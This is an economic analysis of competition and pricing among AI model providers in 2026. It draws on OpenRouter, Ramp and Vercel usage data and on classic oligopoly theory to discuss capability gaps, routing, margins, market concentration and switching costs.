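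Mozilla's comparison of Kimi K3 with closed models shows that the gap varies by task. Kimi K3 ranked first in a contest where developers judge website code without knowing which model wrote it, and it came within half a point of GPT-5.6 Sol on command-line tasks. In professional knowledge work, Claude Fable 5 led it by 92 Elo points, which corresponds to winning about 63 percent of direct comparisons. The gap was wider for very long documents. When models had to find several facts in a text of a million tokens, Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded 89 percent of the time and the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro 41 percent. Many of these results come from the models' developers, who choose which tests to publish.

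In October 2026 Epoch AI also tested six models on 11 tasks from its own staff's work, such as designing graphics, writing short research reports and building data tools. It gave the models about as much background as a new employee would get. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra roughly tied for first. The closed frontier models did best on well-defined tasks such as coding and data analysis, and Mantell and Stewart write that the open-weight models struggled even with those. This suggests that the practical gap between closed and open-weight models is larger than a difference of a few index points would imply, but each model attempted each task only once, and all the tasks came from one organisation.

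In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested the two new leaders and four other models on real Epoch AI work. None of the six met Epoch AI's standard for an employee, so even the two at the top of the index needed a person to correct or finish their work.

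## Which customers need the best model?

Even the best models fell short on Epoch AI's own work, but a lot of paid work is much easier. OpenRouter sorts requests into twelve uses, and customers leave old models at very different speeds across them. If only frontier models kept their value, customers would leave old models quickly in all twelve. Zhang and colleagues measured how long a frontier version takes to lose half of its share of the tokens in each use. The table shows the half-life their decay rule predicts for nine of the uses.

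| Use | Share of classified tokens | Measured half-life | Predicted half-life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 51% | 9 weeks | 12 weeks |
| Technology | 22% | 14 weeks | 17 weeks |
| Science | 10% | 15 weeks | 18 weeks |
| Role-play | 10% | 29 weeks | 18 weeks |
| Finance | 2.5% | 19 weeks | 15 weeks |
| Legal | 0.9% | 22 weeks | 26 weeks |
| Translation | 0.9% | no decline | 22 weeks |
| Health | 0.8% | 38 weeks | 22 weeks |
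| Trivia | 0.1% | 37 weeks | 63 weeks |

The predictions differ mainly because θ, the sensitivity of demand to capability, varies by use. It is 3.0 in programming, 0.5 in trivia and between 1.5 and 2.3 in the other ten uses. If two versions cost the same and differ only by one unit of capability, the more capable one has about 21 times the appeal of the other in programming, but less than twice the appeal in trivia.

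The rule does well on average, with versions across the twelve uses declining at 0.96 times the predicted rate. The estimates of θ come from data that end in May 2025, so Zhang and colleagues also tested the rule on versions released later, which declined at 1.03 times the predicted rate.

The rule is less good at ranking the uses. It correctly identifies the four that decline fastest (programming, technology, science and finance), but it gets the order of the other eight mostly wrong. The predictions for those eight, apart from trivia, are similar, so small errors can change their order.

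The prediction fails most clearly for translation. Zhang and colleagues explain that translation customers keep adopting a new version for most of its first year, which hides any later decline. When they measured from each version's peak, they found a decline at about a third of the predicted rate. Measuring from a peak usually exaggerates a decline, so slow adoption can't be the whole explanation. Perhaps customers with a working translation system see little reason to test another one.

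The same difference shows up inside individual applications. A frontier version loses about 9 percent of its share a week in coding tools and 4 percent in role-play and creative writing. Filling in the weeks after a version left an application's top ten narrows the gap, to 5 percent a week in coding and 3 percent in the other uses.

### Why small errors matter in long tasks

Programming is also where customers most often give a model a long task to carry out on its own. OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* separates automated use from human use based on the activity of each API key, the credential an application sends with its requests. In October 2026, conversations averaged 112 turns on keys with agent-like activity and 6 on keys with human-like activity.

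Suppose that one failed turn ruins the whole task. The chance of finishing is then the chance of success on each turn, raised to the power of the number of turns.

| Success at each step | Task of 6 steps | Task of 112 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 94% | 32% |
| 99.5% | 97% | 57% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 89% |

A model that succeeds at 99.5 percent of steps makes half as many errors as one that succeeds at 99 percent. In a short task the customer would hardly notice the difference. In the long task, the better model finishes 57 times out of 100, compared with 32 for the other model.

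Whether the stronger model is worth paying for depends on how much a failure costs. If an attempt at the long task costs $1 with the weaker model and $2 with the stronger one, the stronger model is the better buy when a failure costs more than about $4, the price of a few minutes of a programmer's time.

Real agents can also detect and correct their mistakes. If the weaker model corrected four out of five of its errors, it would in effect succeed at 99.8 percent of steps and finish the long task 80 percent of the time. A model's ability to check its own work can therefore matter as much as its accuracy at each step.

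For a task of fixed length, the benefit of a better model eventually runs out. Raising the success rate per step from 99.9 to 99.95 percent increases the chance of finishing a 112-step task only from 89 to 95 percent. But customers can give a more reliable model longer tasks, so for some work there is no obvious limit to the value of greater capability. At 1,120 steps, a model with a 99.9 percent success rate per step finishes only a third of its tasks.

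Spending through Vercel, which hosts web applications and passes their requests on to AI models, fits this account. In May 2026 Vercel found that Anthropic, whose models were among the most capable and expensive, received 65 percent of this spending. Anthropic's share was 70 to 80 percent for coding agents, back-office agents and tools that build applications, where Vercel considers the stakes high.

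### When a cheaper model is good enough

Other work has a standard that a model either meets or doesn't. A program that sorts customer emails into five folders gains nothing from a model that can also prove theorems. The economist Christian Catalini makes this argument in a newspaper essay, *AI시장, 세 갈래로 쪼개지고 있다* ("The AI market is splitting three ways", 2026). Catalini expects buyers to choose on cost, speed and reliability once several models can summarise, classify or translate well enough, but to keep paying for the best model in new research, difficult programming and cyber defence, though only while it stays ahead.

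Other models can also become good enough for work that used to need the best model. OpenRouter reports that in January and February 2026 only a few developers had models that could work well on their own. Agent use then cost $1.00 per million tokens, compared with $0.82 for human use. As the year went on, open-weight models became good enough for much of the agents' work. By early November, the price was $0.12 for agent use and $0.41 for human use.

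OpenRouter's average price fell from $0.88 to $0.14 per million tokens during 2026. *OpenRouter年度报告* (2026), as summarized by the Chinese news site 凤凰网, attributes 33 percent of the fall to reusing stored text and 28 percent to customers moving to cheaper open-weight models. Agents reuse a lot of stored text, which costs about an eighth as much as new text, so part of the fall had nothing to do with the choice of model. Still, customers moved to open-weight models while agents were coming to dominate the platform, so compounding errors don't force every agent to use a frontier model.

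Mozilla used METR's data on task length to estimate which jobs require a closed model. It concluded that open-weight and closed models can both do jobs that take a person less than eight hours, and that neither can do jobs of more than twelve, so customers would need a closed model only for jobs between those lengths. But METR's lengths are those at which a model succeeds half of the time, and few customers would accept that success rate. Anthropic has also replaced the closed model in the comparison, Claude Opus 4.6, several times since.

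A customer can also train a cheaper model for one kind of work. *Three forces are reshaping the AI cost structure* cites an experiment by Harvey, which makes AI software for lawyers. Harvey trained the open-weight Kimi 2.6 further on examples of legal work and ran it on 100 legal tasks. The training raised the share of tasks on which Kimi met every requirement from 11 to 15 percent. Anthropic's Opus reached 14 percent. A difference of one task in 100 is too small to show which model was better, but Opus cost about 11 times as much, at $954 for the whole set against $84 for Kimi. Both models failed more than four fifths of the tasks by Harvey's standard, so a much better model would still have been valuable.

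### Shares of tokens and shares of spending

In 2025, open-weight models cost about a tenth as much as closed models with similar benchmark scores, but most customers still chose closed ones. Open-weight models handled 31 percent of OpenRouter's tokens in the first week of December 2025 and 78 percent in the week of 23 November 2026. Closed models still accounted for nearly three quarters of spending in that later week, because their tokens cost roughly ten times as much on average.

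Both figures are correct, and each side of the argument can cite the one that supports it. The share of tokens measures how much text each kind of model processes, while the share of spending is a better guide to who earns the revenue, though not to who makes a profit.

| Where and when | Models | Share of tokens | Share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenRouter, November 2026 | Open-weight | 73 to 78% | just over a quarter |
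| Vercel, June 2026 | Open-weight | 29% | under 4% |
| Ramp, September 2026 | Opus, Fable, Sol and (in spending) Astra | 45% | 68% |

The second row comes from Vercel's *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026). The third comes from Ramp, which provides American businesses with payment cards and expense-tracking software. Its customers use open-weight models much less than OpenRouter's do. In *Addressing myths on business AI spend* (Kharazian, 2026), Ramp's lead economist puts open models at 1 percent of business spending on AI, excluding companies that run the models on their own machines. OpenRouter's figures therefore show what developers do when switching is easy, but are a poor guide to the average company.

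Frontier models' share of tokens on Ramp fell from a peak of 53 percent in August 2026 to 45 percent in early September, according to Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2*. Some companies had made a cheaper model the default for all their employees, and most of the growth came from mid-range models such as GPT-5.6 Terra and Anthropic's Sonnet. But the frontier share was higher than at the start of July, and if total token use grew by 18 percent or more in those weeks, the number of frontier tokens didn't fall.

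Their share of spending then rose slightly, from 67.7 percent to 69.5 percent in October, as Kharazian (2026) reports in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*. Engineering teams accounted for 72 percent of the spending that Ramp could assign to a department, so the customers who spend the most do the kind of work where demand responds most to capability. Customer service grew from 0.8 percent of this spending in June to 13.3 percent in October, and Kharazian expects much of that work to go to faster, cheaper models.

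These figures use a broad definition of the frontier that includes Anthropic's second-best models, Opus, as well as its best, Fable. Businesses spent most of their money on very good models and only a small part of it on the single best one. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis* looked at Fable 5 separately in its first month, when it was the most capable model on sale. It accounted for only 6 percent of the tokens that businesses bought from Anthropic and 11.4 percent of their spending there. OpenAI's flagship GPT-5.6 Sol, at about half of Fable's price, accounted for 25 percent of OpenAI's tokens and 23 percent of its revenue from these businesses.

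(It may seem odd that a flagship had a smaller share of spending than of tokens. But old models can be expensive to use. In April 2026, businesses paid an average of $2.31 per million tokens for GPT-4o and $1.42 for the much newer GPT-5.5, according to Ramp, after discounts for stored text.)

Kharazian also offers evidence that companies want better models as they gain experience. Frontier models make up 25.2 percent of a company's AI spending just after the first month in which it spends $100 on AI, and 64 percent by month 21. This challenges the idea that customers try the best model first and then trade down. However, Kharazian defines a frontier model as one that costs more than $15 per million output tokens. That definition includes GPT-5.5, which cost $30, but excludes GPT-5, which was OpenAI's best model in August 2025 and cost $10. Some of the increase may therefore come from OpenAI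 raising the price of its flagship rather than from a change in what customers wanted.

The analyst Chris Selland ran into a similar problem with OpenRouter's data in *Are Frontier Models Overshooting?* (2026). Use of models costing at least $5 per million input tokens seemed to fall by 34 percent in five weeks, but one provider had cut the price of one model from $5 to $2, which moved it out of the group. With that model counted at its original price, use of expensive models rose by 2 percent. These models still lost market share because the whole market grew by 68 percent.

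### How routing divides the work

A company with both easy and difficult work can use more than one model. Routing software sits between an application and the models and sends each request to the cheapest model predicted to handle it. Some routers follow fixed rules, such as sending every translation to a small model. Others estimate how difficult a request is, or try a cheap model first, check the answer and pass the request to a better model if the answer fails the check.

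Suppose a company has 1,000 requests, and a cheap model can handle 800 of them. The cheap model costs 1 cent per request and the frontier model costs 10 cents. Sending everything to the frontier model costs $100. With a perfect router, the company spends only $28, $8 on the easy requests and $20 on the difficult ones. The frontier model then handles 20 percent of the requests but accounts for 71 percent of the spending, a split similar to the one between closed and open-weight models on OpenRouter.

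If the cheap model improves enough to also handle half of the difficult requests, the frontier model's revenue falls from $20 to $10, even though its price and quality haven't changed. To replace the lost revenue, its provider needs customers to bring new work that the cheap model can't do.

Routing has become a standard feature of developer tools, according to Sacra's *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year*, which lists Vercel, the coding tool Cursor and Ramp among the companies that offer it. But routers are far from perfect. A router that mistakenly sends a difficult request to a cheaper model saves a few cents and may cause an expensive failure. Switching models in the middle of a long task also loses the discount on stored text, because one model can't reuse what another has processed. Choosing a model once per task is often simpler. Databricks, which sells data software to large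 companies, does this in its router for programming work.

Some developers use a single model for the whole application instead of routing requests between models. That model has to handle the application's hardest request, so a company may pay for a frontier model even though most of the work doesn't need one. Better routing would reduce that spending.

### Why demand responds less to capability than before

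Zhang and colleagues estimate that θ for OpenRouter as a whole fell from 3.19 before May 2025 to 2.56 afterwards. By that estimate, a version 0.3 units ahead of an otherwise identical rival had 2.6 times its appeal before May 2025 and 2.2 times afterwards.

One explanation for the fall is that customers care less about capability because more models are now good enough for them. Another is that they care as much as ever but the leading models have become more alike. Zhang and colleagues note that the fall happened as customers concentrated on a few frontier versions that differ little in capability.

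Smaller differences between models shouldn't change θ itself, which measures the response to each unit of difference, but they can lower the estimate of θ. Benchmark scores contain errors, and as the real differences shrink, errors make up more of the measured differences. Customers may also choose between two nearly equal models based on speed or habit.

The evidence slightly favours the second explanation. Customers who had become thriftier would probably respond more strongly to price, but the estimated response to price didn't change, although the researchers warn that this estimate is weak. If customers cared a fifth less about capability, frontier versions released after May 2025 should also have lost share about a fifth more slowly than the earlier estimates predict. They lost it at about the predicted rate, though the margin of error is wide enough to hide a slowdown of that size.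 The fall in θ may also be partly chance, because both values lie within the margin of error for the whole period.

Kharazian similarly attributed the weak demand for Fable 5 to mid-range alternatives that were also very good. "It's not that businesses aren't willing to pay high prices," Kharazian told Fortune, as quoted by Roytburg (2026) in *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom*. In December, newer data suggested that price cuts explained most of the slowdown in spending, and Kharazian put less weight on customers trading down than in September.

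If models have merely become alike, a provider that gets far ahead would win customers as quickly as before. If most customers already have what they need, it would win only those with the hardest work. Selland points out that purchases can't show which explanation is right, because many companies, to be safe, buy more capability than the job requires. Selland proposes taking real business tasks, fixing a pass mark in advance and running each task on cheaper and cheaper models until one fails.

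## When can a provider charge well above cost?

A customer who needs the best model may pay a lot for it, but not if another provider sells one nearly as good for less. The price a provider can charge therefore depends on its competitors as well as on what the model is worth to the customer.

The French mathematician Joseph Bertrand described the worst case for sellers in 1883. Suppose two companies sell the same product, each unit costs them $1 to supply, and either could serve the whole market. If one charges $2, the other can charge $1.99 and take every customer. The first then charges $1.98, and the undercutting stops only when both charge $1. Two sellers are enough to remove the whole margin. Even a company that spent a lot on training will keep cutting its price down to $1, because refusing a sale won't bring that money back.

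In Bertrand's argument, the products are identical, both sellers have spare capacity, customers buy from whoever charges less, and neither seller worries about how the other will respond. If any of these assumptions fails, sellers may be able to charge more than cost.

Companies that sell access to the same open-weight model come close to Bertrand's example. Zhang and colleagues compared prices for 43 open-weight models, each offered by its developer and at least two other companies. The developer charged more than the cheapest host in 86 percent of 2,833 daily comparisons, and typically 3.7 times as much. DeepSeek's usual price was only about 1.1 times the cheapest host's, but Alibaba's was almost six times. These are list prices, so they don't show how many customers paid the higher amount. Hosts also differ in speed and reliability, so customers weren't choosing between identical services.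 Still, competition doesn't automatically bring every price down to the lowest one, even when anyone can download the model.

### The next best model limits the price

In 1982 the economists Avner Shaked and John Sutton showed that two sellers can avoid Bertrand's price war by offering different levels of quality. The better product sells at a high price to the customers who value quality most, and the other sells more cheaply to the rest. Neither seller wants to match the other's quality, because they could then compete only on price.

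In Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt's 1992 model of economic growth, each new product makes the previous one obsolete and earns its owner a profit until the next one arrives. If the improvement is large enough, the owner can charge as much as a monopolist would. Otherwise the older product limits the price, because customers will go back to it if the new one costs too much.

For example, suppose a failed task costs a customer $20 in wasted time and repairs. An open-weight model costs $1 per task and succeeds 70 percent of the time, so failures add an average of $6 per task, for a total cost of $7. A frontier model succeeds 85 percent of the time, which cuts the average cost of failures to $3, so the customer will pay up to $4 per task for it. If the open-weight model's success rate rises to 82 percent, its total cost falls to $4.60, and the frontier model's provider can charge no more than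 $1.60.

The table adds a third case, in which a rival frontier model succeeds 84 percent of the time and is sold at cost. Running either frontier model is assumed to cost $1.50 per task.

| Customer's best alternative | Its price | Its success rate | Most the frontier model can charge | Gross margin at that price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight model | $1.00 | 70% | $4.00 | 63% |
| Improved open-weight model | $1.00 | 82% | $1.60 | 6% |
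| Rival frontier model | $1.50 | 84% | $1.70 | 12% |

In the third case, the open-weight model can still be at 70 percent, far behind the leader. The leader can nevertheless hardly charge more than cost, because customers have a better alternative than the open-weight model. A lead of several months over open-weight models therefore protects a provider's margin only if its frontier rivals also charge well above cost.

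The leader can restore its price by improving its model. When the open-weight model succeeds 82 percent of the time, the leader's model needs a success rate of 97 percent for the leader to charge $4 again. But even with a perfect model, the leader couldn't charge more than $4.60 for this task. As followers improve, the leader increasingly depends on customers bringing harder tasks, or tasks where failure costs more.

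Customers also lose different amounts when a model fails. With the open-weight model at 70 percent, a customer who loses $200 per failure would pay up to $31 for the frontier model. A customer who loses $2 per failure would pay at most $1.30, which is less than the model costs to run. A provider that sells one model at one price must either charge the first customer less than they would pay or lose the second customer. This is one reason to sell a range of models, such as OpenAI's Astra, Sol and Luna.

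Open-weight models can hold prices down without taking many customers. The industry analyst Nick Patience wrote in *Edition 15* of his newsletter (October 2026) that they "don't need to win market share to set the price". *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) argues that being able to leave strengthens a customer's bargaining position even if the customer stays. It cites industry reports that DeepSeek's prices have set the level for AI services in China since early 2025, including for customers who never used DeepSeek.

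A much cheaper alternative doesn't always force a price cut. He and colleagues describe DeepSeek V3 as broadly comparable to GPT-4o at about a twentieth of the price. Yet GPT-4o's price changed only once while it was on OpenRouter, and its share declined in steps. If customers had seen the two as equally good, GPT-4o would have had to become far cheaper or lose nearly all its business at once. Some customers must have found GPT-4o better for their work, or thought switching wasn't worth the trouble. Cheaper alternatives affect providers mostly by taking customers and limiting what they can charge for their next models.

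### Why a growing market may have room for only a few providers

High margins normally attract new companies, which then compete the margins away. *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (Sutton, 1991) explains why a market may stay concentrated if companies improve their products through fixed spending, such as research or advertising.

Suppose all providers together earn $10 billion a year after the cost of serving customers, and each must spend $2 billion a year to keep its model at the frontier. Five equal companies can break even. If the market grows tenfold and the cost of staying at the frontier doesn't change, fifty can. But a better model brings in more money in a larger market, so each company has a reason to spend more on quality. If that raises the cost of staying at the frontier to $20 billion a year, still only five can break even.

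AI fits this theory fairly well. Customers respond strongly to quality, and the cost of training the most advanced models has been roughly tripling every year. But in Sutton's theory, having few companies in a market doesn't guarantee that they make much profit. The five companies in the example earn high gross margins and spend all of their gross profit on staying at the frontier.

Very rich newcomers have also entered the market. In *Concentrating Intelligence*, Korinek and Vipra (2024) note that Elon Musk's company xAI had one of the three highest-rated models within 17 months of its founding. They take this as evidence that anyone willing to spend enough can challenge the leaders. In October 2026 Meta released Muse Wonder, which Patience describes as its first model at the frontier alongside those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Three days later, Meta gave away the weights of another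 large model, Muse Spark Open. Meta makes its money from advertising, so it can afford to lower prices in a market where OpenAI and Anthropic need to make money.

Followers need less computation than leaders, so they may also be able to enter just behind the frontier for much less money. Du puts the cost of training GPT-4.5 at $340 million and that of DeepSeek V3 at $5.4 million, a 63-fold difference. The two models were not equally capable, but a follower can limit the leader's price without matching its capability, as the example with the 82 percent success rate shows.

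Du also compared training costs with prices across 18 models and found that models costing 1 percent more to train sold for about 0.43 percent more. At that rate, a model that cost 63 times as much to train would sell for six times as much. Du interprets this as providers passing part of their training costs on to customers. A more likely explanation is that models that cost more to train tend to be better and cost more to run, since providers in Bertrand's market couldn't pass on money already spent. With only 18 models, the relationship is barely distinguishable from chance.

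### What the margin formula can and can't tell us

Zhang and colleagues use their demand model to calculate the gross margin that would bring a provider the most profit:

**(p − c) / p = 1 / (λ(1 − S) + ε)**

Here *p* is the price and *c* is the cost of serving one more unit. λ (lambda) measures how strongly customers respond to price when they choose a model. *S* is the combined market share of all the provider's versions. ε (epsilon) measures how much remaining customers reduce their use when the price rises.

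A provider can charge more if customers care little about price, which makes λ small. It can also charge more if it has a large market share, because some customers who leave one of its versions will move to another version it sells.

The estimates of λ range from 0.69 to about 2. For a version with a small market share, a 10 percent price rise would reduce use by about 6 percent and increase revenue by 3 percent at the low end of this range. At the high end, it would reduce use by about 17 percent and revenue by 9 percent. The table shows the most profitable margins if ε is zero. The three market shares come from the earlier example of a provider that falls behind its rivals, keeps level with them or gets ahead. The last row uses a value of λ outside the estimated range for comparison.

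| λ | 14% market share | 27% market share | 46% market share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.69 | no limit | no limit | no limit |
| 1.39 | 84% | 99% | no limit |
| 2 | 58% | 68% | 93% |
| 4 | 29% | 34% | 46% |

"No limit" means that the formula gives a margin of more than 100 percent, which is impossible. Customers would care so little about price that the provider could always make more money by raising it. Providers evidently don't behave as if this were true, so either λ is higher than 0.69 or they keep prices low for other reasons, such as winning customers while the market is growing.

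Zhang and colleagues got 0.69 by comparing versions with different prices, after adjusting for capability and other measured differences. This probably understates how much customers care about price, because expensive versions may have advantages that benchmarks miss, which would make customers seem willing to pay more for the same quality. Measuring how demand responded when providers changed the price of a closed model gives 0.87, with a plausible range of 0.36 to 1.49. But such changes are rare, and demand was often already shifting before they happened.

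The researchers got two higher values, 1.39 and 1.87, by assuming a gross margin of 73 percent and working backwards through the formula. Because these values assume high margins, they can't be used to test whether margins are high. The 73 percent figure comes from the comparison of open-weight developers with the cheapest hosts of their models, and may not apply to closed models. Another estimate, based on how much more providers charge for more capable models, ranges from 1.62 to 2.05.

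OpenAI's summer discount, which raised daily use of GPT-5.6 Luna 13.8-fold, is more informative. A rise that large would have required a price cut of about 98 percent if λ were 0.69, compared with 73 percent if λ were 2. A temporary sale can exaggerate the response, because customers try a model while it is cheap or bring forward work planned for later. Even so, the result suggests that λ is towards the upper end of the range, at least for inexpensive models and customers who can switch easily.

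Zhang and colleagues set ε to zero because they couldn't tell from their data whether it was positive or negative. If customers use more tokens when prices fall, the margins in the table are too high. The average request from a coding agent grew from 41,000 tokens in March 2026 to 118,000 in October, while the quality-adjusted price fell, but better agents would have taken on longer tasks anyway. If ε were 0.5, the margin for a provider with 27 percent of the market and a λ of 2 would be 51 percent instead of 68 percent.

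Current price data are therefore consistent with either moderate or strong pricing power. A provider could estimate its pricing power more precisely by charging randomly chosen customers slightly different prices for the same model.

### Scarce computing capacity

Even identical products can sell for more than cost when there aren't enough of them. Suppose two companies host the same open-weight model at a cost of $1 per unit, and each has enough chips to supply 40 units a day. Customers want 100 units a day at $1 but only 80 at $3, so both companies can charge $3. Neither has any reason to undercut the other, because it couldn't serve the extra customers. Each earns a gross margin of 67 percent without any advantage over its rival. Once new chips allow them to supply 100 units or more, competition can bring the price back to $1.

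Shortages like this are likely in AI because providers order computing capacity long before they know how much customers will want. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Dwarkesh Patel that a provider makes a profit when it has underestimated demand and a loss when it has overestimated it. A provider with too little capacity has less left for research, but nearly all of its capacity earns money from customers. By this account, a provider may have a profitable year simply because it bought too few chips.

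The provider may not keep the extra profit from a shortage for long. If it rents its chips, their owner can charge more when the contract ends. Providers with long contracts at old prices gain the most from a shortage, and those that need more capacity immediately gain the least.

In principle, economists could tell a shortage from a capability lead by checking whether the prices of ordinary models rise too, which only a shortage should cause. At the end of August 2026, the price of the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Flash rose almost fourfold in a week. The end of its promotional price is a likelier explanation than a shortage, because in the same week V4 Pro, a larger model in the same family, returned almost to its price before a 75 percent cut in June.

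### Restraint without an agreement

Providers may also avoid a price war because they expect rivals to match any price cut. Suppose two companies each sell 100 units a month for $10, at a cost of $4 per unit, and each makes $600. If one cuts its price to $8 and takes the whole market, it makes $800 that month. The rival then matches the cut, and both make $400 a month from then on. The company that cut first gains $200 once and loses $200 every month afterwards. If both companies understand this, they can keep the price at $10 without discussing it. Economists call this tacit collusion.

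In the earlier example of the two frontier models, if the rival charged $3.80 rather than selling at cost, the leader could charge $4 again. Open-weight models would then limit what both could charge.

Some features of the AI market favour restraint, where providers avoid undercutting each other. There are few leading providers, and their list prices are public. When Anthropic and OpenAI charged the same for their best models in September 2026, each could expect the other to notice a price cut immediately. But matching prices don't prove restraint, because companies that compete hard also end up charging the same. Frequent releases make restraint harder, since each new model is an opportunity to offer more for less. Private discounts for large customers also make it harder, because rivals can't see them. The two companies' price cuts in November suggest that any restraint is weak.

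Providers could also hold back by improving their models more slowly. In Zhang and colleagues' simulation of two companies overtaking each other, each releases four times a year if a release costs 0.6 percent of the market's annual revenue. If the two coordinated to maximise their joint profit, each would release three times a year. The leading providers in the real market release at least four times a year, which looks more like competition. But the difference between three and four is small, and nobody outside the companies knows exactly what a release costs.

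### Will AI be like the cloud or the airlines?

Amodei expects the AI industry to resemble cloud computing, which has three or perhaps four large companies. Entering the cloud business takes enormous sums and rare skills, and a new competitor would lower the margins that had attracted it. Amodei also thinks models differ more than cloud services do, for example in style and in the kinds of programming they are good at. He describes margins in such industries as "not astronomical, but they're not zero".

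To explain this, Amodei referred to Antoine Augustin Cournot's theory, in which companies choose how much to supply and the price adjusts until customers buy all of it. The theory suits industries where companies have to order capacity in advance. If the companies are identical, each one's margin is a monopolist's margin divided by the number of companies. Where a monopolist would earn a 60 percent margin, two companies would each earn 30 percent, three would earn 20 and ten would earn 6. *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* (2025) points out that most of the fall in margins comes in moving from one company to a few.

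Cournot's theory supports Amodei's claim that margins needn't fall to zero, but it can't explain very high ones. Since a monopolist's margin is less than 100 percent, three identical companies must each have margins below 33 percent. If Anthropic's margin on inference really rose above 60 percent in 2025, as the analyst Dylan Patel said, something else must have contributed, perhaps a better model for some kinds of work, loyal customers or rivals that competed less aggressively than Cournot assumed.

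Dwarkesh Patel objected that "your margin is limited by how good the alternative is". He thought frontier companies can make money only while they keep making progress, because otherwise others would catch up. Amodei disagreed, saying that high entry costs can keep an industry to a few players. His argument is strongest if followers must spend nearly as much as leaders, but DeepSeek's record suggests that they can copy most of a leader's progress cheaply.

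Airlines are the usual example of an industry that is useful to its customers but unprofitable for its owners. Dubach (2026), in *AI Models Are the New Rebar*, reports that the world's airlines earned an average net margin of 0.8 percent between 1945 and 2000, then lost more in the following decade than they had earned in that whole period. He quotes David Cahn of the investment firm Sequoia, who warned that businesses with high fixed costs and low marginal costs tend to compete until prices fall to marginal cost. But Cahn was writing about the rental of AI chips and made an exception for monopolies and oligopolies, so his warning doesn't contradict Amodei, who expects an oligopoly.

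The best counterexample, which Dubach describes, is Amazon's cloud business. It has cut its prices 134 times since 2006, yet its operating margin reached a record 39.5 percent in early 2025. Profits can therefore be high while prices fall, if costs fall too and customers stay. Dubach attributes Amazon's success largely to the cost of leaving its cloud and doubts that AI models can hold customers in the same way. If he is right, having only three or four providers won't be enough to give AI companies the margins of cloud companies.

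An AI provider can use unsold computing time to train its next model, whereas an airline's empty seat is worthless once the plane takes off. The airline therefore gains from selling the seat at almost any price above the cost of carrying one more passenger. The AI provider has less reason to cut its prices when demand is weak, though it may have to if it is short of cash to pay for its chips.

### How concentrated is the market?

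Competition authorities often measure concentration with the Herfindahl index. They square each company's percentage share of the market and add up the results. A monopoly scores 10,000, four equal companies score 2,500, and a hundred equal companies score 100.

Du reports that the concentration index for language models fell from 4,558 in early 2023 to 2,086 in early 2026. Over the same period, OpenAI's share fell from 65 to 34 percent, and the combined share of the four largest companies fell from about 95 to 81 percent. DeepSeek's share grew from nothing to 13 percent within 18 months. Du concludes that the market is now only moderately concentrated.

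It isn't clear whether Du's market shares refer to revenue, tokens or users, because the datasets Du describes cover prices and models, not sales. DeepSeek's low prices would make its share of revenue much smaller than its share of tokens. Du also counts a market as highly concentrated only above 2,500, but US authorities lowered that threshold to 1,800 in their December 2023 merger guidelines, so 2,086 is still highly concentrated by the newer standard.

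Zhang and colleagues find a much higher concentration index, about 3,500, for revenue on OpenRouter in spring 2026. Anthropic was the largest seller there, while OpenAI was the largest in Du's figures. Concentration depends on which customers and models the market includes.

Even an accurate index wouldn't measure pricing power directly. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on supply-chain chokepoints, cites the economist Carl Shapiro's warning that a market can become more concentrated simply because the most efficient companies win customers. In Bertrand's model, two identical sellers have an index of 5,000 but no margin.

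In November 2024, Korinek and Vipra thought the market was close to Bertrand's model of price competition. In a public contest where users compare answers without knowing which model wrote them, the best model would beat the fourth-best only 57.7 percent of the time. OpenAI had cut the price of generating text by 92 percent in under 20 months, and many observers thought leading providers barely covered the cost of running their models. A year earlier, OpenAI had been well ahead. By the time Korinek and Vipra revised their paper, 16 developers had models that were better than the original GPT-4.

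They still expect economies of scale to push the market towards concentration. Economic Policy's *AI monopolies*, a summary of an earlier draft, warned that the market for the most advanced models might become "extremely concentrated". They also worry about companies that own several parts of the supply chain. A company that sells both computing capacity and models, for instance, could favour its own models over its customers'. Margins reported since then suggest that their description of prices as close to cost was out of date within about a year, at least for Anthropic, but whether the market will become concentrated is still an open question.

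The OECD policy brief *Artificial Intelligence markets* (2026) says that the expected economic gains from AI depend largely on markets staying open to newcomers and on customers being able to switch cheaply. *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* cites earlier work by the OECD and the UK's Competition and Markets Authority for the view that the markets for chips, cloud services and access to frontier models are closer to a concentrated oligopoly than to perfect competition. Concentration in the chip and cloud markets could reduce AI providers' margins by raising the prices they pay.

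### Which conditions hold in December 2026?

A big enough advantage for the customer's work can let a provider charge well above cost, and so can a severe shortage of capacity. The following conditions don't all have to hold.

1. Failures are expensive for the customer. This is true of much programming and other long tasks, but not of simple work such as sorting emails.
2. The next best model is clearly worse. Open-weight models usually are for several months after a frontier release. OpenAI's and Anthropic's best models are close overall, so neither company has much of an advantage except in particular kinds of work.
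3. Few companies can afford to compete. Most can't pay for frontier training, but Meta's arrival in October shows that the richest companies still can.
4. Customers respond weakly to price. The estimates disagree, and the large response to OpenAI's summer discount suggests that developers who can switch easily respond strongly.
5. Computing capacity is scarce. Benedict Evans described a shortage in July 2026. Any extra margin from it should shrink as new data centres open, unless demand keeps growing faster than supply.
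6. The leaders avoid undercutting one another. November's price cuts are evidence against this, although a 20 percent cut is far from a price war.

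## What keeps customers when a provider's model no longer leads?

A provider without the best model can still charge well above cost if switching would cost its customers more than they would gain before the provider catches up. Suppose a rival's model would save a company $20,000 a month, but switching would require $20,000 of testing and programming. If the current provider will catch up in three weeks, the company would save only about $14,000 by then, so it should stay. If catching up will take six months, the company would save $120,000 and should switch.

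The size of the customer matters too. A company that would save only $200 a month would need more than eight years to recover the $20,000. Zhang and colleagues use this reasoning to explain why old versions lose customers gradually. A buyer has to test a new version on its own work and adapt its software before the move pays off. Large buyers recover that cost within weeks, and small ones may never recover it. (Large companies often have more software to adapt, though, so their costs are higher as well.)

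### What could tie a customer to a provider

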